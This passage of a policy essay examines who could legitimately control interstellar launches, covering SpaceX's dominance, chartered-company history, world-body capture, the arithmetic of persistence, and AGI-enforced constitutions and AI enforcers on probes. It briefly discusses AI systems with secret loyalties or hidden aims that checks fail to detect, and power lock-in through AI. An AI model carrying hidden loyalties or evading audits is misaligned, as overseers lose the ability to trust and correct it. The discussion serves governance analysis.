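Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. Torges adds oversight by different branches of government, published specifications for how government AI should behave, and support for civil society.

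Sharing a model conflicts with safety when the model is dangerous. A developer could reduce the conflict by giving a legislature's experts and outside evaluators supervised access to the model without handing it over. They would at least know what it could do, but could not use it to defend themselves.

A launch controller could buy AI systems from two unrelated developers and require both systems to agree before an interceptor fires. A secret loyalty in one system could then not cause an attack on its own, but the rule would not restrain a president whom both systems obeyed. Training AI to refuse illegal orders would help against a general who broke the law, but less against a ruler who had changed the law first.

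All of these safeguards depend on someone being able to enforce them. A government can audit an AI company as long as the government is stronger, but if the company becomes the dominant actor, no one will be able to make it submit to an outside audit.

### SpaceX and the chartered companies

Governments can become dependent on a company long before it is stronger than they are. In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a June 2026 working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that SpaceX is gaining a position like that of the East India companies. SpaceX's share of all mass sent to orbit rose from below 10% in 2014 to close to 80% in 2025, and its share of American mass reached 94%. China's launch market is similarly concentrated, but in a state-owned company, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which had a 93% share in 2025.

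SpaceX's own figure is slightly higher. According to Fortune (2026), the company stated in its share prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 20 May, that it had launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit in each year since 2023. Neither figure amounts to launch control, because SpaceX cannot stop the rockets that carry the rest.

Marcuzzi and Terzi attribute SpaceX's lead to a feedback loop between its rockets and satellites. Reusable rockets pay off only if they fly often, and there were too few customers for that. SpaceX created its own demand by building Starlink, which accounted for 72% of its launches in 2025. More launches made each one cheaper, and Starlink's profits, about $4.4 billion that year, paid for further development. The company is about ten years ahead of its competitors. Marcuzzi and Terzi accept that a new technology could eventually displace it, but think the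 rules it helps set might outlast its lead, as many of the East India companies' arrangements did.

SpaceX, which launches most of what reaches orbit, is also an AI developer. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that it acquired xAI, Musk's AI laboratory. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that AI took $7.72 billion of the company's $10.1 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, or about three-quarters. A company with both businesses would have a head start over other private developers if it ever tried to impose launch control.

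SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, so for now it needs outside funding. Investors could in principle restrain it, but that depends on who has the votes. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares in October. Companies with two share classes commonly give one class ten votes per share. If Class B carries ten votes per share and Class A carries one, Class B holders have 39% of the shares and 87% of the votes.

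The comparison with the chartered companies rests mainly on this mixture of private ownership and public power. England's East India Company, first chartered in 1600, could make treaties, govern territory, administer justice and wage war. The politician Edmund Burke called it "a state in the guise of a merchant". Its home government came to depend on it for money and influence. In 1693 a parliamentary investigation found that the company had been buying support with its own shares, including £1,200 a year for prominent members of Parliament and ministers. Nearly a quarter of members of Parliament held its stock, and they voted against putting it under the Crown.

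Rivalry between states also protected the companies. Britain did not want to weaken its company while the Dutch and French had theirs, just as the United States has little reason to slow SpaceX during a race with China. Marcuzzi and Terzi point to a quarrel in 2025 as a sign of how dependent the United States has become on SpaceX. President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire Dragon, the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to take over.

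Marcuzzi and Terzi find that governments tended to reform the chartered companies only after the consequences of leaving them alone had become hard to ignore. A banking crisis in 1772 left the East India Company short of credit, and the next year Parliament introduced a government-appointed governor-general. A stronger bill in 1783 failed in the House of Lords and brought down the ministry. Britain took direct control of the company's territories only in 1858, after famine, fiscal crises and a large rebellion in India. The Dutch company was effectively bankrupt when the state nationalised it in 1795.

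This evidence comes from a small number of companies, and over two centuries almost any reform will follow some crisis. The 1813 law that ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India is a partial exception, because it came when the company's twenty-year charter was due for renewal. These renewals gave Parliament a regular occasion to demand changes. A launch controller's authority could also expire after a fixed term unless others renewed it. Waiting for a crisis to prompt reform would be very bad here, because the crisis might be an interstellar launch that nobody could undo.

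The analogy with the East India Company is also weaker on force, because the company became a government by conquering and taxing people, and there is nobody in space to conquer. Marcuzzi and Terzi reply that companies can gain power through monopoly, weak law and states' dependence on them, even where nobody lives. That seems right for leverage over satellites, but a company would still need weapons, or an ally with weapons, to stop a foreign rocket.

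Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that any government will deliberately weaken its own champion, so they look for ways to depend on it less:

- attaching conditions on competition and access to data to government contracts
- paying to keep alternative rockets available
- putting a government-appointed representative on the company's board
- taking a minority stake in the company
- coordinating purchases with the other Artemis countries to support at least one other supplier.

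Contracts may give the government less leverage over SpaceX than they once did, because most of the company's launches are now for Starlink, but Starlink still needs government radio licences. A public stake could make matters worse if it gave the government a share of the profits from keeping others out. Alternative rockets look like the most useful safeguard on the list because a country that can launch without the dominant company doesn't have to rely on its promises, though they also give everyone another way around a launch ban.

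### Standards for a legitimate controller

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish between whether people believe an institution has the right to rule and whether it actually has that right. They focus on the actual right, for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A launch controller with good propaganda could persuade people that it has the right to rule when it does not.

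Buchanan and Keohane reject some simple tests of legitimacy. Requiring the consent of every state is too demanding, because it would give tyrannies a veto, and too weak, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring the consent of democracies is better, but a small democracy may have no real choice about joining, and its voters have little control over what distant officials do afterwards. Worldwide democracy is not feasible because there is no global political community to support it. They also reject perfect justice as a requirement, since people disagree about what is just and need working institutions to make progress towards justice.

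Their own standard combines several conditions:

- *Consent:* democratic states that respect rights continue to agree to the institution.
- *Minimal moral acceptability:* it does not persist in violating the most basic human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- *Comparative benefit:* it provides something that people couldn't get without it, and no feasible alternative would provide significantly more.
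- *Integrity:* its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals.
- *Openness to challenge:* it explains its decisions and gives outsiders enough information to contest them, including the rules about whom it answers to.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these conditions it satisfies: moral acceptability, benefit and integrity. A valuable institution might be legitimate despite a failing it could correct, if there is no acceptable alternative. Requiring institutions to disclose information helps outsiders judge whether they meet these conditions. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that hides its records to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, which gives the buyer good reason to assume the worst.

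A dominant state's best argument under this standard is comparative benefit. If the only alternative were unregulated launching, with somebody launching next year, the state's control might be worth accepting for a time. This argument would weaken once a world body became feasible, so the state would have a reason to prevent that from happening. The state would also fail on integrity if it exempted itself from its own ban.

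The standard may be too lenient for launch control. Buchanan and Keohane designed it for institutions that generally don't use force, and they made it less demanding than the standard many philosophers apply to states. A body that can shoot down a rocket, possibly with people aboard, should have to meet a stricter standard.

### The objection to a kind master

A controller might do well on most of these counts and still leave everyone else at its mercy. The republican tradition in political philosophy objects above all to this kind of dependence. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may never give a harsh order. The slave is still unfree and has to stay in the master's favour.

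A law can restrict people without dominating them if they share control over it, can challenge how officials apply it, and know that it binds the officials too. A launch ban that met these conditions could therefore be compatible with freedom. People would not be free if their permission to launch depended on a ruler's mood, so Dolman's benign gatekeeper would fail this test even if it approved every reasonable flight plan.

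Ukraine's use of Starlink is a small example. In 2023 Musk wrote that he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to activate the network near Crimea because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right, but Ukraine's government had no court or vote through which to contest his refusal.

Some philosophers, notably Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master is almost certain never to interfere, the supposed slave is almost as free as anyone else. For a launch ban lasting generations, this disagreement matters less than it seems to. If the chance that a ruler turns abusive is only 1% a year, the chance that it happens within a century is

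1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Goodwill would then be a poor guarantee on either view of freedom.

The table applies both tests to the four possible controllers.

| Controller | Who has consented | Who could punish an abuse | What a refused outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single state | Its own voters, if it is a democracy | Its courts, legislature and voters | Ask again or retaliate |
| Alliance | Its member governments | Other members, by withdrawing support | Apply to join, ask again or retaliate |
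| AI developer | Its owners | Its home government, while that is stronger | Ask again or offer money |
| World body | Its member states | Members, an independent court and auditors | Appeal, if the treaty creates a court |

A democratic state can protect its own citizens from domination fairly well and still dominate everyone else. Foreigners may benefit somewhat from its courts and free press, but they can't vote its leaders out. An alliance of forty democracies would have a stronger claim to consent, and its members could restrain each other. Countries outside the alliance would be no freer than under a single state unless they could join on equal terms. Even within it, the other members could come to depend on the one that owned the interceptors.

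An AI developer does worst on both tests. No public has consented to its rule, and its accounts and technical secrets would make its conduct hard to judge. Once it was stronger than its government, even the citizens of its own country would depend on its goodwill, however gently it governed.

A world body can pass the test where the others cannot, because it can give the people it governs a share in making its rules. The treaty alone does not achieve this. Refused applicants would need written reasons and an appeal to judges whom the strongest members could not dismiss, and the inspectors would need power over those members too. A more radical republican worry is that enough members could always conspire to take over. No institution can rule this out, but a plot that needs a majority of governments is harder to organise and hide than one ruler's decision.

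### Vetoes and capture in a world body

Real international institutions often fall well short of these conditions. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto enforcement against themselves and their allies. On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. The UN Charter also requires all five to ratify any amendment, so each can block the abolition of its own veto. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the council's legitimacy is in doubt if its way of making decisions leaves it unable to achieve one of its accepted main goals, stopping large-scale human-rights abuses.

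A launch body with the same veto rule would give five countries the privileges of a dominant power and the appearance of world consent. A small country might find it harder to object to them than to a conqueror. Leaving out the veto avoids this problem, but the great powers might then refuse to join, and the body couldn't stop them from launching.

Capture can happen without a veto. Buchanan and Keohane describe the World Bank as highly accountable, but mostly to its biggest donors. They also cite the political scientist Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the IMF repeatedly relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. In 2003 Libya chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members included several notorious abusers.

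Corruption can be equally damaging. From the 1990s, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and buy $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614 suppliers. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government. At least one senior UN official profited, and neither the Security Council's overseers nor the Secretary-General's office followed the prescribed accountability procedures. A permit for a first interstellar launch could be worth far more than a cargo of oil, so a launch body should expect larger bribes.

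Members can also misuse inspections. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used a UN weapons-inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. Inspectors looking for launchers would need access to the most advanced factories in the Solar System, and a powerful member could use the inspections to steal designs or choose targets. Other countries might then have a legitimate reason for keeping inspectors out.

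Independent auditors, separate inspection teams and published decisions would reduce these risks. The inquiry into Oil-for-Food exposed the kickbacks, and Buchanan and Keohane think journalists and campaign groups can deter officials who don't know what outsiders have found. But a dominant power could refuse such an inquiry. Publicity also works slowly, and the harm from a corrupt permit would occur on the day of the launch.

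### Caplan's case against world government

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks unity is the deeper danger. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he asks whether a world totalitarian state could emerge and what would keep it in power. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao's death. He then asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

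A totalitarian state can last if each leader hands power to somebody equally committed. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would not face this choice, because it would have no rivals to keep up with. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy likewise argues that no foreign army could overthrow a world tyranny and no freer country could set its subjects an example.

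Emigration would also stop working as a check on power. Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". A world government on Earth would still leave them one way out, founding an independent settlement elsewhere, but launch control would block it. Somin adds that voters already know too little about national politics and would find a world government even harder to monitor.

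Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), puts the unconditional probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%, but admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. Caplan also warns, more relevantly for launches, that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for creating a world government, in which case "unification itself is the greater threat". A launch ban rests on this kind of fear, that one mistake could ruin the future everywhere, and a would-be tyrant could use the fear even if it is justified.

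A world body that controlled launches would not have to be a world government. Its members could keep their own taxes, police, courts and armies, and dissidents could still cross borders on Earth. The body could also limit its weapons to the few dozen interceptors that might be enough to stop large space rockets one at a time. These could not disarm a nuclear power, so nuclear-armed members would still have a way to resist it.

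Caplan's argument gives reason to worry that such limits could erode. If someone launched several rockets at once, the body would ask for more interceptors, and it might then seek control of factories and later of research. Constitutional protections often fail in emergencies. In 1942 the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them US citizens, and two years later the Supreme Court upheld the policy of removing them from the West Coast. A launch body would need limits that its members could enforce against it, for example by keeping the interceptors' crews under several national commands and letting the body's powers lapse unless members renewed them.

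The same argument is at least as strong against a single dominant power. A state or company that had outgrown the rest of the world and closed off space would already have removed most of the outside checks that Caplan wants to preserve, and nobody would have had the chance to write limits into a treaty first. Caplan would probably prefer neither arrangement, since he thinks moderation and inaction are underrated. That is reasonable if early launches are not very dangerous. But if one launch could do irreversible harm, leaving everyone free to launch is also risky, and the choice depends on whether that risk is larger than the risk of tyranny.

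## How long control could last

A launch controller might need to stay dominant for far longer than any past power has, because even short versions of the long reflection last for centuries. Great powers have usually lost their lead through a mix of rising costs, copied technology, war and disobedience among their own people. AI might remove several of these causes, which would make both good and bad rules much harder to undo.

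### Rising costs and spreading technology

Gilpin's explanation of decline, in *War and Change in World Politics*, starts with how a dominant state divides its limited income among protection, consumption and investment. Protection becomes more expensive as rivals multiply and grow stronger, and allies contribute little because they know the dominant state will defend the existing order in its own interest. Consumption also tends to grow faster than the economy as a society gets richer, and governments find it very hard to cut. They risk defeat if they cut defence instead, and cutting investment weakens the economy that pays for everything else.

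This happened to the Dutch Republic. In the mid-seventeenth century it led Europe in finance and industry and had the most technically advanced ships. As its enemies increased, it raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. Food prices rose, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive. The country didn't become poorer in absolute terms, but Britain overtook it.

Dominance can become unaffordable even if its cost grows only slightly faster than the state's income. Suppose it initially costs 10% of income, and the cost grows at 4% a year while income grows at 2%. The cost would reach 26% of income after 50 years and all of it after about 119 years.

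According to E-International Relations' summary of Gilpin, technology also spreads from leading powers to rising ones and lets them develop abnormally fast. A launch controller is more exposed to this than the Dutch were, because a rival wouldn't have to overtake it. A much poorer country could end the wait for everyone if it learned to build a small probe and hide the launcher.

Gilpin's examples, however, are of leaders whose rivals were never very far behind. A country with 98% of world output could pay for interceptors with a small part of its income, and nobody could copy its hold on most of the Sun's energy. Wealth would help less against another cause of decline that Gilpin describes. People who inherit dominance come to think of it as natural, so they neither make concessions to challengers nor accept sacrifices to hold them off. After a century without an attempted launch, a legislature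 might well question whether to keep paying for interceptors.

### Rivals that expect to be shut out

A controller may face the greatest danger just before its control is complete. In July 1941, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended its oil exports to Japan. Japan had been getting about 80% of its oil from America and had roughly two years of reserves. Its leaders concluded that their position would only get worse, and in December they attacked.

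A country facing a launch ban could reason in the same way. Suppose that its freedom to launch is worth 100 to it, and that a war to keep that freedom would cost 20. It thinks it has a 30% chance of winning such a war now but only a 5% chance in ten years. Then

fight now: 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10

fight later: 0.05 × 100 − 20 = −15.

The country attacks now unless the leader offers it something worth more than 10, such as a guaranteed share of later launches. It must also believe the leader will honour the offer in ten years, when the country can no longer fight. Binding institutions of the kind Ikenberry describes are one way to make such a promise believable.

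The historical evidence that great powers behave like this is mixed. Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* uses a data set of wars since 1648 and finds no support for power-transition theory, which attributes major wars to shifts in relative strength. It finds that rising and dominant powers went to war far more often over standing than over security or material interests. This is only partly reassuring, because a rule that let only one country leave the Solar System would severely damage the others' standing. Lebow also expects such wars to become much rarer because war no longer serves these motives well, though no government in the data set had to decide whether to give up other star systems permanently.

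### The Proclamation of 1763

Control can also fail without a foreign rival. On 7 October 1763, Britain forbade its colonists to settle the territory between the Appalachian Mountains and the Mississippi, which it had just won from France. It hoped to avoid expensive wars with the Native nations who lived there. Britain was by then the strongest power in eastern North America, and the people it had to restrain were its own subjects.

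Many of them ignored the ban. Adverts 250 Project's *August 12* (2017) reproduces a notice of August 1767 in which John Stuart, Britain's superintendent of Indian affairs for the southern colonies, demanded obedience to the proclamation. Five weeks later George Washington, then a Virginia planter and legislator, wrote to William Crawford, who lived near the frontier (*Letter from George Washington to William Crawford (September 17, 1767)*). Washington regarded the proclamation as a "temporary expedient" to calm the Native nations and thought it must lapse within a few years. He warned that anyone who missed the present opportunity would never regain it. He wanted Crawford to find the best land beyond the line and mark it to keep other settlers away. Washington would pay for the surveys and secure legal title as soon as he could. He asked Crawford to keep the plan secret and to pretend to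 be hunting.

A launch ban could produce the same behaviour. If companies expect the ban to end, they have a reason to build launchers early under another pretext, such as asteroid mining, because those that prepare first will get the best star systems. Once several have done this, the ban becomes harder to maintain, because each can cite the others to justify its own preparations. The people best placed to prepare would live under the controller's own government, and some might sit in its legislature, as Washington did in Virginia's.

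Britain found enforcement expensive and ineffective. In 1767 soldiers from Fort Pitt drove settlers off Redstone Creek, but many soon came back. Britain had already tried to make the colonists pay part of the cost of its American garrisons, and Gilpin traces the start of the American Revolution to that effort. In 1768 Britain negotiated a new line further west and withdrew troops from many frontier posts, and in 1783 it lost the territory.

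The border around the Solar System would be easier to police than the boundary Britain drew along the Appalachians in 1763, because an interstellar launcher needs a great deal of industry and gives off a lot of heat, whereas a family could cross the mountains on foot. But British soldiers could evict settlers who had already crossed, and a power in the Solar System might not be able to do the same to settlers who had reached another star.

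### The arithmetic of persistence

Let h be the chance that a controller loses control in any one year, and suppose that it stays constant. The chance that the controller still has control after T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ.

| Yearly chance of losing control | Still in control after 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
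| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

A 2% yearly risk of losing control would be low for a government, but it would make control very unlikely to last through a wait of several centuries. For control to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million.

A controller also has to deal with every cause of failure, because the risks add up. Suppose that each year it has a 1% chance of losing to a foreign rival, a 0.5% chance of falling to a revolt and a 0.5% chance of missing a secret launch, for a total of about 2%. Eliminating the foreign rival would raise its chance of lasting 50 years from 36% to only 61%.

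Nobody would know h in advance, but the longer control lasted, the more reason there would be to think h was low. Someone might at first consider a yearly risk of 2% and one of 0.1% equally likely. If control then lasted a century, they should think the 0.1% figure about 87% likely, because a regime with a 2% yearly risk would probably have failed by then. Both the rulers and their opponents would then have some reason to expect control to last much longer.

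The risk need not stay constant, either. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines rulers who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The lengthening periods can make control last much longer, but they don't guarantee permanence. If the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, they have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and a 12% chance of surviving twenty, or about ten million years. To last indefinitely, they must also keep reducing the risk per period. If they halve it each time, starting from 10%, their chance of never losing power is about 81%.

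### A constitution enforced by AI

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could make the yearly risk small enough for institutions to last almost indefinitely. MacAskill's version of the argument begins with a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution, which could include a launch ban. It would take four steps:

- *Align:* train an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
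- *Empower:* put the AGI in charge of the country, or build every military and police machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
- *Copy:* store the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in many places.
- *Check:* reload the original at intervals to test whether the working versions, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

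MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the American constitution meant.

Copying is the most reliable part of the scheme. Suppose there are ten stored copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the machines replace any losses every January. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Even over a billion years, the total risk would be about one in a hundred billion. An enemy who attacked all ten sites together could have a far higher chance of destroying every copy. Copying also preserves any flaws in the original.

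Other technologies could remove the weakness Caplan saw in totalitarian states, which is that rulers must eventually hand power to somebody equally committed. A ruler might stop ageing or continue as a digital mind. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such copies might not trust one another, however. Rulers who did die could design successors with the preferences they wanted. If most new citizens were also designed minds, a regime could make them content with its rules, so it would hardly need to watch them. None of them would want to settle beyond its limits, as George Washington did when he sought land west of Britain's 1763 Proclamation Line.

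People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and party members might be pressured to prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Government leaders who thought settling the stars was sinful could then go on thinking so whatever they learned.

Gilpin's causes of decline would be much weaker under such a regime. Machines don't demand a rising standard of living, and an AGI with a fixed goal wouldn't grow complacent about it. Better forecasting would prevent many of the mistakes that bring governments down. Once society had discovered nearly everything it could, no new invention would upset the balance of power, but rivals would have time to catch up technologically, and control would then depend on which side held more resources.

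A group of countries could use the same methods as a hegemon. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to uphold it. Each would have to verify that the other had done so, which requires reading an AI's goals reliably from its weights. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle and that both sides might want it, because it could spare them the harm of a conflict. Many countries could enforce a launch treaty in the same way. AI would therefore not make a dominant power's control more durable than a world body's, provided that the countries reached an agreement before one of them could dictate terms.

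### Weak points in the argument

The scheme depends on giving the original AGI goals that match the constitution. If they differ even slightly, every copy has the same defect, and the check does not reveal it because it compares the working versions with the defective original. Developers in late 2026 could not reliably rule out hidden aims in their models, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed. Better methods may come, but a power in a hurry to secure itself might not wait for them.

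Even a loyal AGI would have to apply the constitution to technology its drafters did not foresee. Suppose the constitution forbids any craft "able to found a self-sustaining settlement", and centuries later somebody wants to launch a telescope that can repair itself and make spare parts. The original AGI could rule on the telescope only after someone had explained the new technology to it, and whoever prepared the explanation could influence the ruling. A more precise rule, such as a limit on mass, would leave less room for manipulation but would eventually become obsolete.

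A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the same paper, raised a different objection, that several undying institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting and so undergo natural selection as living things do. This is a good objection if no institution can defeat the others or protect itself from them. A complete hegemon would have no rivals and so would not face this selection, at least until independent settlements existed.

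A controller confined to the Solar System also couldn't rule out the arrival of aliens. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. A permanent launch ban might likewise leave other star systems to aliens, who wouldn't be bound by the ban.

The remaining assumption is that rulers would want to lock in the future at all. MacAskill thinks at least some would, because people have so often tried. Between 1209 and 1229, for example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Power helps rulers protect whatever they value, so they have a reason to keep extending their rule a little longer. MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen, but estimates that events this century will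 remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be. Most of that reduction would come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

### After the first permitted launch

The controller has only one star system to police until it permits a launch. After that, it also has to police settlers light-years away, where a government on Earth can't enforce much. Kevin Kohler, cited by Forethought, observes that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a nineteenth-century ship took from England to Australia. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest other star, about 17 times as long, and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

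A self-described non-scientist, writing for the consultancy Arb Research after a couple of days' thought, suggests that a government might prefer not to found colonies. It could instead send machines to collect energy and materials from other stars and bring them home. Transport would waste a lot of these resources, but the government might accept that to keep control over how the rest were used. This poses a problem for launch control, because the machines would be most useful if they could copy themselves, and a self-copying industrial base is hard to tell apart from a settlement. One reader pointed out in a reply that a government able to fix its colonists' values permanently would have less reason to avoid founding colonies.

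Whether anyone could recapture a rebellious colony depends on the balance between attack and defence. The AI researcher Beren Millidge examined the extreme case in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025): a war between two equally matched civilisations, each with the energy of a whole galaxy and nothing useful left to invent. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to spend far more than the defender, and would probably lose more than it could gain. 80,000 Hours' Rob Wiblin goes through the weapons:

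- A laser gives no warning, but a beam from Andromeda arrives 2.5 million years after firing, and the light used to aim it was already 2.5 million years old. Habitats that change course at random will be somewhere else.
- A projectile can steer towards its target. At 90% of light speed, it would give the defender more than 250,000 years to see it coming and push it off course.
- An invasion fleet has to slow down, which makes it conspicuous for thousands of years, and it then faces an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

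Slowing down also adds a lot of mass, because the ships must carry their braking fuel with them, as the passage from Millidge in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains. For example, if a ship travels at a tenth of light speed and its exhaust leaves at half that speed, the standard rocket equation gives e² − 1 ≈ 6.4 tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of ship.

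An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds errors in several of Millidge's steps but concludes that the result probably still holds. It notes, for instance, that ships could brake with magnetic sails instead of fuel, and that deflecting a heavy projectile takes enormous energy. Its most important objection for launch control is that the predicted stalemate depends largely on Millidge's assumption that the two sides are equal. A new colony and the civilisation that sent it would be very unequal. Millidge also makes an exception for young civilisations, which a surprise attack could destroy with few resources.

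Distances between neighbouring stars are much shorter too. A projectile from the Sun at 90% of light speed would give a colony at the nearest star less than six months' warning. The width of mirror needed to focus a laser is

D = 1.22λL/r,

where λ is the light's wavelength, L the distance and r the radius of the spot. With a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres in radius, a laser in Andromeda would need a mirror about two-thirds as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To hit a planet at the nearest star, about 160 kilometres would be enough.

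A controller with most of the Sun's energy might threaten its nearest colonies for a while. But it would learn of a rebellion only after four years, and its projectiles would take nearly five more to arrive. A colony whose industry doubled every year would have grown about 500-fold in those nine years, and might have dispersed or sent out probes. The controller could destroy a planet more easily than govern it, and might hesitate to kill everybody there over a broken rule. It could not threaten colonies further out in this way. Wiblin expects the land grab that permanently divides the galaxies to take a few million years.

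### An AI enforcer on every probe

If enforcers can't follow a probe, they might travel with it, and Forethought proposed AI enforcers for this purpose. A supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A* had already mentioned the idea in passing. In that scenario, which the AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

Forethought wants the enforcers to prevent three kinds of harm: a wasteful race to seize resources, catastrophes that could spread across the universe, and the creation of suffering on an enormous scale. To stay strong enough to overrule everyone in its colony, each enforcer would have to monitor heavy industry and make sure that any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or too weak to interfere. It would let a probe leave only with another enforcer aboard. Colonists could ask it to enforce contracts with people in other systems, and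 it might collect taxes for shared purposes such as research. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

Even the first fast, self-copying probe would need an enforcer. If it left without one, the settlers might outrun or overpower an enforcer sent later. Slow probes, or probes that cannot copy themselves, would not need one, but Forethought admits that nobody yet knows at what point a probe becomes dangerous.

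Enforcers would have to be extremely reliable, because Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all settlements and the whole future to stay well below one. By its earlier figures, about 10²¹ stars are reachable. If each had an enforcer and one in a trillion failed, a billion star systems would have no working enforcer.

Identical enforcers would also give every colony the same weakness. Suppose any one design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every enforcer fails. With ten independent designs, each used in a tenth of the colonies, the chance that all fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one design fails is

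1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Several designs are better if the damage stays local, since most colonies would still be safe, but a single design is better if one rogue colony could destroy everything, for example by triggering vacuum collapse. Forethought acknowledges this trade-off but can't settle it, partly because nobody knows whether such a collapse is possible. It cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilisation could cause one.

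Forethought lists other drawbacks. The enforcers' code would itself be a lock-in. A code that covered too much and was hard to change could stop moral and social progress, but someone would evade a code that was too narrow or rewrite one that was too easy to change. The surveillance would conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. The enforcers could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had separated the galaxies for good, which would free most of the people who will ever live, but suffering could then go unchecked. The deciding issue for Forethought is whether engineers can guarantee that an enforcer will enforce only its narrow code. If they can't, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal.

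The enforcers could receive updates from Earth, for instance after scientists discovered a new danger or voters added a prohibition. The expansion of the universe would eventually stop these updates from reaching the most distant colonies. Until then, whoever controlled the transmitter would have some power over every settlement, and a group that staged a coup in the Solar System could send new orders to all of them. A dominant power that had promised to release its colonies might find this power hard to give up. As a partial remedy, each enforcer could reject any update unless several independent bodies had signed it and the change stayed within limits set before departure.

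### Keeping a good rule and correcting a bad one

It is good for a rule to last when it prevents something irreversible and people can still change their minds about everything else. A temporary hold on launches fits this description well. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated that cosmic expansion puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. At that rate, waiting a million years would lose only 0.02% of them. But people would have to live under the hold, and all of them would remain exposed to any disaster that struck the Solar System.

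MacAskill suggests that America's founders may already have achieved a kind of lock-in, because some of their liberal values have lasted for 250 years and could shape a world order enforced by AI. Those values lasted partly because later generations could amend the constitution. The original version of 1787 required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it took a civil war and an amendment in 1865 to abolish slavery. An AGI that took its instructions from the original might have kept enforcing that requirement forever.

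A world body could include an amendment process in its treaty, but members could use it to remove good rules as well as bad ones. Suppose the members review a launch ban every 20 years, and each review has a 30% chance of ending the ban if it has become a mistake and a 2% chance if it is still justified. The next table compares a ban that one vote can end with a ban that takes two successful votes in a row to end.

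| Votes needed to end the ban | Average time to end a mistaken ban | Chance of ending a justified ban within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67 years | 64% |
| Two in a row | 289 years | 2% |

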